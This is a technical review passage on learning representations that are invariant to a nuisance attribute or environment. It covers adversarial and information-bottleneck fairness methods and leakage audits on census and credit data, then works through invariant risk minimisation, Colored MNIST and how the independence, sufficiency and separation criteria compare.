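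Something similar happens in practice. When Moyer and colleagues retrained an adversarial method by Xie and colleagues, the adversary trained alongside the encoder predicted s badly, but a fresh one predicted it easily. In *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021) found that some adversarial encoders had hidden s only through the scale of z. After standard rescaling of the coordinates, a classifier no more complex than the original adversary could recover s. Moyer and colleagues still acknowledge that adversaries may be easier to train or less restrictive in some applications.

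### Audits on personal data

Moyer and colleagues audited three methods on two datasets using a post-hoc adversary, a new classifier trained to predict s from the finished representation. The Adult dataset contains 45,222 US census records, where y is whether a person's income exceeds $50,000 and s is the person's sex. The German dataset contains 1,000 financial records, where y is a good or bad credit rating and s is one of two age groups. Lower accuracy in predicting s is better.

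| Method | Adult, s | Adult, y | German, s | German, y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always guessing the majority | 0.675 | 0.752 | 0.725 | 0.695 |
| VFAE | 0.882 | 0.842 | 0.717 | 0.720 |
| Adversarial method of Xie and colleagues | 0.888 | 0.831 | 0.811 | 0.695 |
| Conditional bottleneck | 0.776 | 0.842 | 0.698 | 0.710 |

On Adult, the bottleneck leaked roughly half as much about s as the other methods did, without lowering label accuracy. The post-hoc adversary beat the majority guess by 10 points with the bottleneck, compared with 21 for each of the other methods. By Fano's inequality, the bottleneck's z still contains at least 0.14 of the 0.91 bit in s, against at least 0.39 for the VFAE and 0.40 for the adversarial method, so it is still some way from being independent of s.

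The German dataset is too small to draw many conclusions from. The adversarial method leaks more information about the hidden attribute than the other two methods, but all three label accuracies are close to each other and to the accuracy of always guessing the most common label.

The measured leak depends heavily on the strength of the post-hoc adversary. Moyer and colleagues reproduced the VFAE's low reported leak with logistic regression, which Louizos and colleagues had also used, but networks with more layers recovered much more of s. The bottleneck leaked least on Adult at all four adversary strengths, from logistic regression to three hidden layers. *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training*, which takes its comparison figures from earlier papers, lists the VFAE's leak on Adult as 0.67, no better than guessing, whereas the audit in the table gives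 0.882. I would trust the higher figure, since one successful recovery of s is enough to show that z contains it.

Gupta and colleagues later proved that a small I(z;s) limits how far any classifier's selection rates can differ between two groups. They also tested the conditional bottleneck on Adult over a range of penalty weights, scoring each method on its trade-off between accuracy and the difference in selection rates. The conditional bottleneck scored 0.182, better than three adversarial methods (0.087 to 0.155) but worse than a method that combines an adversary with an information penalty (0.251).

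The paper's own method, which scored 0.307, makes two changes. It maximises I(z;y|s) instead of I(z;y), because information about y that overlaps with s conflicts with the penalty. It also replaces the decoder with a contrastive test, since a good reconstruction requires z to keep most of the input. The test scores how well a function can match an input to its own z among the z vectors of other people with the same s.

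### From records to images

The 2018 paper has only one image experiment, on MNIST, where s is the digit. The decoder redraws a handwritten digit as any other digit while keeping its slant and thickness, though some styles fail to carry over between curved and straight digits. The experiment shows what z retains but doesn't measure how much information about s leaks into z, and the test images come from the same collection as the training images.

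Moyer, Ver Steeg and colleagues (2019) ran a more demanding test on brain scans in *Scanner Invariant Representations for Diffusion MRI Harmonization*. They used two scanners with two settings each, treated the four combinations as values of s, and aimed to convert a scan from one combination to another. They trained on nine people and tested on five others, using small patches of seven voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels. They also added an adversary that judged the reconstructed patches, so their method was no longer adversary-free.

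The converted scans had lower error than those of an earlier method in each of the six conversions. But in the model that covered all four combinations, a post-hoc adversary identified the correct combination from z with accuracy 0.41, compared with 0.25 for guessing. The accuracy was also 0.41 without the penalty on I(z;s), and rose to 0.62 only when Moyer and colleagues also removed the autoencoder's own KL term. They conclude that z contains less information about s mainly because z is compressed and the decoder receives s, and that the exact form of the compression matters less. In models for a single pair of combinations, the penalty lowered the adversary's accuracy by 1 to 5 percentage points. These accuracies are for single patches, so an adversary that combined many patches from one scan could probably do better.

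Moyer and Golland (2021), in *Harmonization and the Worst Scanner Syndrome*, argue that if z and the label are each independent of the scanner, predictions from z can contain no more information about the label than the worst scanner provides. This limit holds if z also satisfies separation, because z must then have the same distribution on every scanner among ill patients, and likewise among healthy ones. Independence alone is not enough. Suppose half the patients are ill, and half of each group go to a scanner whose images always show the correct diagnosis. The others go to a scanner whose images show "ill" or "healthy" at random. If z copies what the image shows, it reads "ill" half the time on both scanners, so it is independent of the scanner. It is also right for 75% of patients, although the worse scanner provides no information about the label.

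When the label depends on the site, independence from the site conflicts directly with accuracy. Moyer and Golland point out that if a disease occurs in the data from only one hospital, an invariant model has to either miss it there or wrongly diagnose it at other hospitals.

*Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (2025) tests a relative of the conditional bottleneck. It splits z into a part for the label and a part for the nuisance, and trains an adversary on the label part. On the Yale B faces, accuracy in recovering the light direction fell to 0.20, which is chance for five equal groups, while identity accuracy was 0.90. That would be a large improvement on the VFAE, but the figure's reliability depends on the adversary.

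### Leaks within a label

An audit can also miss a leak if it pools examples from all the labels. Let y and s be independent fair bits, and let z be 0 when they agree and 1 when they differ. No adversary can predict s from z alone better than chance, but anyone who also knows y can work out s exactly.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, looked for such leaks in the vectors that four large pretrained networks compute from images. They used LEACE, a method that edits finished vectors so that the two groups of s have the same mean. On the data used for the edit, a linear classifier for s then scores exactly at chance by construction, so that test is useless as an audit. They tried 85 pairs of CelebA attributes, with one as y and the other as s. For all four networks, information about s remained among faces with the same y. The gap between the ordinary audit and the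 audit within labels was wider for pairs that were more strongly associated.

The same thing happened with chest X-rays, where y was a collapsed lung and s was the presence of a chest tube, a common treatment for it. An attacker with only the edited vectors did worse at finding tubes than someone who knew only the diagnosis. The edited vectors would pass a common privacy test, yet tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. He and colleagues therefore changed the edit to equalise the means within each diagnosis, which aims at separation instead of independence. With this change, a linear classifier regained most of the accuracy on y that it had lost under LEACE.

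### Conditioning on the label instead of the nuisance

The conditional entropy bottleneck has a confusingly similar name but conditions on y and never uses s. Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, minimises

I(x;z|y) − γ·I(z;y)

The first term measures the information z contains about the image beyond its label. Because it equals I(x;z) − I(z;y), the objective is the ordinary bottleneck with β = 1/(1 + γ). In practice, the two methods differ in their bounds: this one compares each image's code with a distribution for its own class instead of one distribution for all images.

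If I(x;z|y) reaches zero, then I(z;s|y) is also zero for every nuisance factor s that affects z only through the image. Separation then holds even if s was never recorded, but only in the training data. If every cow in training stands on grass and every camel on sand, a z that stores only the ground satisfies I(x;z|y) = 0 and predicts the label perfectly, so it scores as well on the objective as a z that stores the animal.

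Early papers also credited both bottlenecks with resistance to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to cause mistakes. Korshunova and colleagues found that weak attacks had made this resistance look stronger than it was. On MNIST, repeating an attack from enough random starting points reduced the ordinary bottleneck's accuracy to zero.

Lyou and colleagues have since applied the conditional entropy bottleneck to photographs and drawings from unseen domains. They give each class a fixed target vector, which a pretrained language encoder computes from a phrase such as "a photo of a dog". The loss pulls each image's z towards its class target and concentrates the codes within each class, without using environment labels. With a standard ResNet-50 network, average accuracy over five benchmarks was 75.4%, compared with 68.3% for the best earlier methods. On camera-trap pictures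 from new locations, accuracy was 59.9%, compared with 53.5%.

Compression accounts for only part of the gain. On the PACS benchmark of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the text targets alone gave 92.6% accuracy, already above the earlier best of 89.4%, and the compression and alignment terms raised this to 96.9%. On DomainNet, which has 345 classes, those terms made a much larger difference, raising accuracy from 35.5% to 58.3%. Lyou and colleagues caution that pretrained networks may have been trained on images like the supposedly unseen ones, which would inflate the scores. Their method kept its advantage with DINOv2, a network they consider less prone to this problem because it was pretrained without labels.

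## Invariant risk minimisation: digits whose colour misleads

Arjovsky and colleagues introduced invariant risk minimisation (IRM) in 2019 to find a representation z on which the same classifier is the best possible in every training environment. IRM needs only environment labels, whereas the VFAE and the conditional bottleneck need a recorded nuisance factor. It relies on the strength of the spurious correlation varying between environments.

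In the two-country example, a z that contains the animal's shape passes this test, but a z that contains only the ground fails because grass is stronger evidence of a cow in one country than in the other.

### The two-level problem

Let Φ be the encoder, so that z = Φ(x), and let w be the classifier that takes z as input. Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e. The problem is then to

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

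subject to: in every training environment e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower Rᵉ than w.

The problem has two levels because testing a single encoder against the condition means solving a separate training problem in each environment.

For squared error and for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the best classifier outputs the average label among examples with the same z. The condition therefore holds exactly when

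E[y|z] in environment e = E[y|z] in environment e′

for every pair of training environments and every z that occurs in both. When y is 0 or 1, its average is the probability that y = 1, so this is the sufficiency criterion, I(y;e|z) = 0. For numerical labels the condition is weaker than sufficiency, because the spread of y around its average may still differ between environments.

A constant z also satisfies the invariance condition if the labels have the same average in every environment. But it carries no information about the label, so the method also minimises prediction error.

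### A regression with a cause and an effect

Arjovsky and colleagues work through an example with three numbers instead of images:

x₁ = Gaussian noise with variance σ²

y = x₁ + Gaussian noise with variance σ²

x₂ = y + Gaussian noise with variance 1

The task is to predict y from x₁, which is a cause of y, and x₂, which is an effect of it. One training environment has σ² = 10 and the other has σ² = 20. Least-squares regression gives these weights, with the mean squared error in brackets:

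| Inputs | σ² = 10 | σ² = 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ and x₂ | 0.09 and 0.91 (0.91) | 0.05 and 0.95 (0.95) |
| x₂ alone | 0.95 (0.95) | 0.98 (0.98) |
| x₁ alone | 1 (10) | 1 (20) |

The best prediction from both inputs is a weighted average of x₁ and x₂. Given x₁, y still has variance σ², while x₂ measures y with an error variance of only 1. Most of the weight therefore goes to x₂, and its share grows with σ². Only the regression on x₁ alone has the same weight in both environments.

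The regression on x₁ alone also has by far the largest training error of the three. ERM on the pooled data, half from each environment, gives weights of 0.06 and 0.94 and a squared error below 1. But if σ² falls to 0.1 in a new environment, ERM's error is 0.88, while regression on x₁ alone has an error of 0.1. If someone holds x₂ at a million, a change Arjovsky and colleagues consider, ERM's predictions are wrong by more than 900,000 and those from x₁ are unaffected.

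Several older approaches also fail to find the rule based on x₁. Minimising the error in the worst training environment is equivalent to minimising a weighted average over the environments, and any such average still favours x₂. Methods that make z independent of e reject x₁ because its variance is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Invariant causal prediction searches for inputs whose prediction errors have the same distribution in every environment, and it rejects x₁ because the distribution of those errors also differs between the two.

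IRM selects the rule that uses the cause of y and ignores the effect. Arjovsky's doctoral thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2019), proves a general version. If the environments include every possible intervention that does not change the mechanism that produces y, a predictor is invariant across them exactly when it uses only the direct causes of y. With fewer kinds of intervention, other predictors can be invariant too. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) uses the same regression to argue that a search for invariance can recover the process that generated the data.

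### From the principle to IRMv1

Solving a new training problem for every environment at every step is impractical with a neural network, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace the condition with a penalty weighted by a number λ.

The obvious penalty, the squared distance between w and the best classifier for each environment, can drive training away from the right encoder. For linear least squares, the best classifier is E[zzᵀ]⁻¹E[zy]. In an example with z = (x₁, c·x₂), c sets how much of x₂ enters the representation, and w = (1, 0) ignores the second coordinate. At c = 0, the right answer, the penalty is zero. At c = 0.01, with σ² = 10, the regression compensates for the tiny second coordinate with a weight of 91, and the penalty is about 8,300. The penalty drops to 1.65 at c = 1 and keeps falling as c grows, so training by small steps would move c away from 0.

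The matrix inverse causes this problem, and multiplying through by E[zzᵀ] removes it. The best classifier satisfies the normal equations, E[zzᵀ]w = E[zy], so the penalty can measure how far w is from satisfying them:

‖E[zzᵀ]w − E[zy]‖²

In the example this equals 100c² in one environment and 400c² in the other. Both are smooth and have their minimum at c = 0.

The penalty can still shrink without anything becoming invariant. If the encoder halves z and the classifier doubles w, the predictions stay the same but the penalty falls to a quarter, and repeating this takes it towards zero. Arjovsky and colleagues prevent this by fixing w and training only the encoder, which can make any invertible change the classifier would have made. They prove that for linear models z can be a single number, the prediction itself, which the classifier multiplies by 1.

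If the loss is half the squared error, the difference between the two sides of the normal equations is the gradient of the loss with respect to w. In this form the penalty also works for other losses, such as cross-entropy. The result is IRMv1, the version that people train in practice:

minimise Σₑ [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ·(gradient of Rᵉ(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)²]

The gradient is zero when scaling all predictions in an environment by the same factor cannot reduce the error there. For the ERM solution in the regression example, the gradient is +0.29 when σ² = 10 and −0.29 when σ² = 20, so the predictions are slightly too large in the first environment and slightly too small in the second. ERM stops there because the two gradients cancel in the pooled data. IRMv1 squares each gradient before adding them, so they cannot cancel. Both gradients are zero only for the weights (1, 0), which give the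 invariant rule, and (0, 0), which always predict zero. The error term is smaller for the invariant rule.

This works only if the weight λ is large. Using x₁ alone raises the summed loss from 0.94 to 15, while the penalty on the ERM solution is 0.17λ. For any λ below about 82, the ERM solution therefore has a lower penalised loss than the invariant one.

IRMv1 has two weaknesses that its inventors acknowledge. The penalty is not convex, so the result can depend on the starting weights. It also tests only whether rescaling the predictor's output would lower the loss, and a predictor can pass that test in every environment even though E[y|z] differs between them. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) presents simple problems in which this second weakness makes IRMv1 do worse than ERM.

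### The linear guarantee

A representation that passes in the training environments is useful only if it also passes in new ones. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that it does for linear models, under four assumptions:

- The label is y = γ·u + ε, where u is a set of hidden variables, γ is a fixed set of weights, and the noise ε has mean zero and is independent of u.
- The input x is a linear mixture of u and other hidden variables v. These may be correlated with u and ε in any way, and differently in each environment.
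- Some linear map recovers u from x.
- There are more than d − r + d/r training environments, and they lie in "linear general position".

Here d is the number of inputs, and r is the rank of the encoder, the number of independent directions of x that it keeps. General position means, roughly, that each additional environment rules out further wrong predictors. Two random halves of one data set are not in general position, because they have the same distribution. With enough environments, almost every choice of their covariance matrices satisfies the condition.

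Suppose, for contradiction, that the encoder passes in every training environment but the predictor is wrong. Each environment then yields a vector that the encoder must map to zero. An encoder of rank r maps only a (d − r)-dimensional space to zero, but vectors from environments in general position span more than d − r dimensions, so the predictor cannot be wrong if the encoder passes in all of them.

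The main difficulty is the number of environments the theorem requires, which is more than 1,090 for 1,000 inputs and an encoder of rank 10. For the regression example it requires more than three, although two are enough. Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic, and their simulations support this. With ten causes and ten effects as inputs, the theorem would require more than 12 environments for an encoder that keeps the causes. IRMv1 had only three, yet it estimated the causal weights more accurately than ERM in all eight versions of the simulation, in most of them by orders of magnitude.

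Arjovsky and colleagues had no such guarantee for neural networks. They could not find a nonlinear version of general position and prove that it almost always holds. The thesis includes a nonlinear theorem that assumes such a condition, but Arjovsky describes the theorem as mostly illustrative. A more specific theorem in the thesis covers a family of problems that includes the coloured digits below. For that family, two environments are almost always enough if E[y|z] is exactly equal in both, but a zero IRMv1 penalty does not ensure this equality.

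### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on images with Colored MNIST, a version of the MNIST digits with an artificial spurious correlation. They prepared each image as follows:

- The preliminary label is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
- The final label y is the preliminary label, flipped with probability 25%.
- The colour s is red if y = 1 and green if y = 0, but with a certain probability it is the other way round. That probability is 20% in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment.

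The digit's shape therefore predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in every environment, and no classifier that ignores colour can do better. Colour predicts it correctly 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment. These training figures match those for the ground in the two countries, so the evidence that colour is unreliable is just as weak.

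The table gives the accuracies, in per cent, that Arjovsky and colleagues report as averages over ten runs.

| Training method | Training environments | Test environment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 17.1 ± 0.6 |
| IRMv1 | 70.8 ± 0.9 | 66.9 ± 2.5 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 ± 0.2 | 73.0 ± 0.4 |
| Best possible without colour | 75 | 75 |
| Guessing | 50 | 50 |

ERM relied mainly on colour and did far worse than guessing when the colours reversed. It also fitted some of the label noise, since its training accuracy exceeded 85%, the most any rule can achieve on new images from the two training environments. IRMv1 recovered most of the lost accuracy without any instruction to ignore colour, but remained 6 points below the network trained without colour.

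Later work supports the view that IRMv1 removed colour from the prediction. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) reports that a network trained with IRM scored 50%, with low confidence, when the input contained colour but no digit. Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2022), in *Fishr*, repeated the experiment and got similar test accuracies, 14.0% for ERM and 65.6% for IRM. On greyscale copies of the test images, IRM scored 66.1%, almost the same as with colour, but ERM scored 71.0%. The ERM network had evidently learned the shapes at least as well as the IRM network, but colour overrode them when it was present.

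### The choice of settings

These accuracies depend on settings that nobody could have chosen from the training environments alone. According to Ramé and colleagues, the settings came from a random search over 50 trials. Training ran for 501 passes through the data. The penalty weight λ stayed low for the first 190 passes so that the network could learn predictive features, then jumped to about 91,257. *Gradient Starvation* states that the task assumes by design that the test environment is available for tuning.

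Without access to test data, the obvious way to choose between settings is to compare accuracy on held-out images from the training environments. On those images, a network that uses colour scores up to 85% and one that ignores it scores at most 75%, so the comparison favours settings that make the penalty ineffective. Ramé and colleagues report results for both ways of choosing, on a related version of the task in which each of the three environments in turn is the test environment. With settings chosen using data from the test environment, IRM averaged 67.7% and ERM 57.8%. With settings chosen using only the training environments, the averages were 52.0% and 51.5%. The experiment therefore shows that IRMv1 can find the invariant rule, but it doesn't show that a user without test data could tell which run had found it.

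The 25% label noise matters as well. Without it, the shape determines the label, and colour adds nothing for a network that recognises digits perfectly. When Ramé and colleagues removed the noise, ERM reached 91.8% on the test images and IRM only 82.2%, though with settings tuned for the noisy version. Ordinary photographs may be closer to the noise-free version. If people everywhere label pictures the same way, by looking at them, then E[y|x] is already the same in every environment and even z = x satisfies the condition. ERM would then learn the right rule from enough varied data. Arjovsky suspects that large networks still rely on grass because they have more parameters than training examples, and training then tends towards the simplest rule that fits.

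### Environments that do not expose the colour

IRM can reject colour only if the same colour predicts the label differently in different training environments. In *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift*, Galstyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2020) tested IRM on coloured digits with two labels, each with two colours of its own. In the first environment, 60% of the images with a given label had one of its colours and 40% had the other. In the second environment, the ratio was 40:60. Using the original IRM code, they found IRM no better than ERM, while training on greyscale images worked perfectly. Using four environments, each with a single colour per label, did not help, and neither did using a convolutional network.

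Galstyan and colleagues do not explain the failure, but the design of the experiment may explain it. If one label comes in red or orange and the other in blue or green, a red image has the same label in both environments, even though the share of red images changes. Colour then predicts y perfectly throughout training, so E[y|s] is equal across the environments and colour satisfies the IRM condition as well as shape does. No value of λ can correct this, because the penalty on a classifier that uses colour is already zero.

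Arjovsky and colleagues warn that splitting a data set into environments by an arbitrary variable may destroy the invariance that the method needs. For example, if the coloured digits were sorted by whether their label was flipped, shape would always predict the label correctly in one group and always incorrectly in the other.

Differences between environments that should be harmless in theory can still reduce IRM's accuracy. *Representation Bayesian Risk Decompositions and Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2020) describes an experiment that kept the colouring task but gave the two training environments opposite mixes of low and high digits. Shape still predicted the label equally well in both, so the correct solution still satisfied the IRM condition. Yet test accuracy dropped significantly when the share of low digits went from 37.5% in one environment and 62.5% in the other to about 23%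 and 77%. The paper suggests that IRM could no longer learn a useful representation from such dissimilar environments.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a spurious feature can look invariant when the environments do not vary the right nuisance factors. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) explicitly assumes that the environments vary these factors in text classification. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) measure the variation in a linear model with Gaussian data. Their parameter γ, unrelated to the weights above, is roughly the largest difference between environments in the average of a spurious feature, once the stable features are known. If γ is zero, even unlimited data may not reveal which features are stable. If γ is positive and the environments vary every spurious direction, the number of examples needed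 in one class of problems is proportional to 1/γ², so halving γ quadruples that number. A few very different environments can therefore be more useful than many similar ones.

The condition about directions fits the 60:40 experiment. The balance between each label's two colours varied there, which would make γ positive, but the difference between the two labels' colours did not. Zhou and colleagues also prove, assuming that a related search problem is hard, that some cases with enough data and variation still cannot be solved by any efficient algorithm. They recommend estimating how much the environments differ before blaming the training method for a failure. One of their estimates compares each feature's correlation with the label across environments. For the colour in Colored MNIST, that correlation is 0.6 in the first training environment and 0.8 in the second.

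## All the criteria compared on three versions of the coloured digits

The Colored MNIST experiment compared IRMv1 only with ordinary training, whereas Federici and colleagues used coloured digits to compare the criteria with one another. They trained five kinds of network with the same encoder and classifier, so that only the penalty differed. They also worked out what each criterion would select if a network could satisfy it perfectly. Finally, they altered the data in two ways, and each change affected which criterion was right.

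### Two sources of test error

Federici and colleagues split the error on test images into two parts. For an encoder without random noise, the split is exact:

excess loss = I(x;y|z) + KL(p(y|z) ‖ q(y|z))

The excess loss is the gap between the classifier's log-loss and the lowest possible log-loss on the test images. All the p's refer to the test distribution, and q(y|z) is the classifier's prediction. The first term is the information about the label in the image that z has lost. If the classifier has learned the training data perfectly, q(y|z) equals the training distribution of y given z, and the second term measures how much the relation between z and the label differs between training and test.

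For Colored MNIST, both terms follow from how often shape matches the label (75%) and how often colour does (85% in the pooled training data, 10% at test). In bits, this gives:

| What z keeps | Information lost | Change in p(y\|z) | Excess loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digit and colour | 0 | 1.59 | 1.59 |
| Colour only | 0.07 | 2.02 | 2.09 |
| Digit only | 0.41 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Nothing | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |

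ERM corresponds to the first row. It loses no information, and all its excess loss comes from the reversal of the colours. Keeping only the digit loses 0.41 bit because colour is also informative in the test environment, but in the opposite direction, which can't be known from the training data. A representation that keeps nothing does better at test than either of the two that contain the colour.

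A training method can't compute either term, because both depend on the test distribution. Ordinary training keeps the first term small on the training data. The invariance criteria are meant to keep the second term small, on the assumption that whatever is stable across the training environments will also be stable at test time.

### Why colour and digit are enough

We can calculate I(z;e) and I(y;e|z) exactly for coloured digits, though not for photographs. The calculation is possible because the label y and the environment e depend on the image only through its digit and colour. Once these two are known, the slant or thickness of the handwriting adds no information about y or e.

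With ten digits and two colours, an encoder is a table of twenty rows, each giving the probabilities of the possible values of z for one combination of digit and colour. Every criterion is a function of the numbers in this table, so a computer can optimise it directly, without images or a neural network. A high test error at the optimum means that the criterion is wrong for the data, while a trained network that does worse than the optimum has a problem in its training or in its approximation of the criterion.

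### The two altered data sets

In the original data, the environment affects only how reliably colour matches the label. One altered version also lets the environment change how often each digit appears, while the label still follows from the digit with the same noise. The other lets the environment change how often each label appears, and the digit then depends on the label. Federici and colleagues found that exact optimisation gives a different result on each:

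| Data set | Independence, I(z;e) = 0 | Sufficiency, I(y;e\|z) = 0 | Separation, I(z;e\|y) = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Digit frequencies change | fails | succeeds | fails |
| Label frequencies change | fails | fails | succeeds |

For example, suppose that the digits 5 to 9 make up 30% of the images in one training environment and 70% in the other. In both environments, a high digit means y = 1 with probability 75%, so the digit satisfies sufficiency. But among images with y = 1, high digits make up 56% in one environment and 88% in the other, so the digit violates separation.

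Suppose instead that 40% of the images in the first environment and 60% in the second have y = 1, and that the digit matches the label 75% of the time in both. Among images with the same label, the digits have the same distribution in both environments, so separation holds. But the probability that y = 1 given a high digit is 67% in the first environment and 82% in the second, so sufficiency fails.

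The size of each violation, in bits, shows what a penalty on it would do:

| Data set and representation | I(z;e) | I(y;e\|z) | I(z;e\|y) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, digit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Original, colour | 0 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| Digit frequencies change, digit | 0.119 | 0 | 0.090 |
| Digit frequencies change, colour | 0.014 | 0.029 | 0.014 |
| Label frequencies change, digit | 0.007 | 0.022 | 0 |
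| Label frequencies change, colour | 0.014 | 0.029 | 0.014 |

When digit frequencies change, a separation penalty is more than six times larger for encoding the digit than for encoding the colour, so it pushes the encoder to discard the digit rather than the colour. When label frequencies change, a sufficiency penalty penalises the digit almost as much as the colour, so it does little to steer the encoder towards keeping the digit and discarding the colour. These trade-offs follow from the identity linking the criteria, since I(e;y) is 0.029 bit in both altered versions and zero in the original.

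### Independence keeps the colour

Federici and colleagues list the mutual information between the variables in each data set. In the original data, colour is independent of the environment, so a penalty on I(z;e) cannot remove colour from the features z.

The penalty can also increase the test loss. Digit and colour are each independent of the environment, but the pair is not, because the digit's class (0–4 or 5–9) matches the colour in 65% of the images in one environment and 70% in the other. A z that contains both violates independence by 0.002 bit, so an encoder under a strict penalty has to discard some information. Of all the representations that satisfy independence exactly, colour alone has the most information about the training labels, at 0.39 bit compared with 0.19 bit for the digit. Enforcing independence would therefore raise the excess test loss from 1.59 to 2.09 bits.

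The study did not include the VFAE or the conditional information bottleneck. A domain-adversarial network represents their criterion because it is also trained to make z independent, though of e rather than of a recorded nuisance. The result on the original data concerns the criterion rather than the network, so it holds for any method that makes z independent of e.

### What the trained networks did

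The five networks penalise different quantities:

| Network | What the penalty measures | Criterion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information bottleneck | Information about the image in z | none of the three |
| Adversarial | How well an adversary predicts e from z | independence |
| Conditional adversarial | How well an adversary predicts e from z and y | separation |
| IRMv1 | How much rescaling the predictions would help in each environment | sufficiency |
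| Risk variance | How much the average loss varies between environments | sufficiency |

The bottleneck does not use the environment label, and compression hurts it here. Colour and digit class each take one bit to store, but colour carries twice as much information about the training labels. As the penalty on information rises, the best encoder therefore drops the digit class before the colour.

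The risk-variance penalty only approximates sufficiency. The best pooled predictor from digit and colour has an average log-loss of 0.42 nats in one training environment and 0.29 in the other, whereas the rule based on the digit has a loss of 0.56 in both, so the penalty separates the two rules in the original data. But equal losses do not guarantee the same p(y|z) in both environments. In the example with changing label frequencies, a rule that predicts the label from the digit with 75% confidence has the same loss in both environments, although the digit violates sufficiency. Conversely, a correct rule has unequal losses if one environment has noisier labels.

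IRM fell short of the exact optimum even where sufficiency was the right criterion, because IRMv1's penalty only approximates that criterion. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) shows that this penalty can stay small for spurious features when the training environments are very similar and those features predict the label well.

Both conditions apply to the coloured digits. The best pooled predictor has an IRMv1 penalty of only about 0.0033 in each environment. Switching to the digit rule removes the penalty but raises the summed loss from 0.71 to 1.12 nats, so it lowers the IRMv1 objective only if the penalty weight λ is above about 62. If colour matched the label 84% and 86% of the time, instead of 80% and 90%, the penalty would be 25 times smaller and λ would have to exceed about 1,600.

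A large λ makes training sensitive to the batch size, one of the two training settings that Federici and colleagues examined. The straightforward estimate of the penalty squares the average gradient over a batch, so random variation in that average inflates the expected estimate. For the digit rule, the true penalty is zero, but with 100 images per environment the expected estimate is 0.0023, not far below the true value for the pooled predictor. With λ = 1,000, this noise adds 4.5 nats to the summed loss. A network that predicts 50% for every image avoids this addition, and its ordinary loss is only 0.26 nats higher than the digit rule's, so training favours less confident predictions. Multiplying gradients from two separate halves of the batch removes the bias, but the estimate remains noisy.

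The other setting is the number of steps the adversary takes for each encoder step. A conditional adversary that sees the colour and the true label can tell the environments apart only by how often colour and label match. The best possible adversary guesses the environment correctly just 55% of the time, and one with too few updates can easily miss such a weak pattern. Extra adversary steps make the pattern easier to find but lengthen training. Batch size also matters because, with 25 images from each environment, the sampling error in the difference between the environments' match rates is as large as the difference itself.

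*Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma, 2022) gives further evidence that a correct criterion is not enough. Kaur and colleagues tuned fourteen existing methods on Colored MNIST with a validation set that resembled the test data. IRM reached 50.0% accuracy, the same as guessing, and ordinary training reached 30.9%. A method that aims for separation by matching the distribution of z between environments within each label reached only 29.4%. Separation succeeds on this data set when optimised exactly, but a network has to detect a violation of only 0.014 bit.

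### Knowing how the data arose

Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, choose the criterion according to the causal structure of the data. They assume that an unknown nuisance affects the image but not the label, and that only the statistical link between nuisance and label varies between environments. Under these assumptions, they prove that only three kinds of causal structure are possible, and each implies a different criterion for a representation that the nuisance does not affect.

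Separation holds when the label causes the features. Wang and Veitch give the example of a system that screens photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. The disease damages the blood vessels in the picture, while the room's lighting, the state of the camera and the use of eye drops vary between clinics. Sufficiency holds when the stable features cause the label and the nuisance affects some of the other features correlated with the label, as can happen when a disease is predicted from many medical tests. Independence holds when a hidden common cause links the nuisance to the label without affecting the stable features. In product reviews, for example, cheerful reviewers may attract readers who are more inclined to call a review helpful, and the size of this effect may differ between books and electronics. Independence is therefore not always the wrong choice, even though it fails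 on all three versions of the coloured digits. But even when independence holds, a representation free of the nuisance does not guarantee that a single classifier works in every environment.

The recipe for the original Colored MNIST derives the label from the digit, but Wang and Veitch treat the label as the cause of the features. Both descriptions fit the data, because p(y|digit) and p(digit|y) are equally stable across the environments. Each altered version keeps only one of these distributions fixed, so only one description fits it.

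Wang and Veitch ran a similar test on a simplified version of the coloured digits. IRM failed when the label frequencies differed between environments. They propose weighting the images so that every environment has the same label frequencies before applying IRM. In the example with 40% and 60%, weighting restores the original data set, in which the digit satisfies sufficiency again. They add that people using IRM already balance labels like this, often without saying so, which changes what the method assumes about the data.

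The same balancing does harm when the digit frequencies differ between environments. In that case p(y = 1) is also 40% in one environment and 60% in the other, but a high digit means y = 1 with 75% probability in both. After balancing, this probability becomes 82% in the first environment and 67% in the second. A user cannot tell from the label frequencies alone which of the two situations applies.

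### Colour as the recorded nuisance

If every training image has a recorded colour, the VFAE and the conditional bottleneck can use that colour as s and aim for I(z;s) = 0.

Requiring the features to be independent of the colour removes the colour, but it also removes part of the digit. The digit's class and the colour agree in 67.5% of the training images (0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.15), because both are related to the label. Their mutual information is therefore 1 − H(0.675), or about 0.09 bit. Independence requires the features to have zero mutual information with the colour, so an encoder whose only input is the digit's class can satisfy it only by storing nothing.

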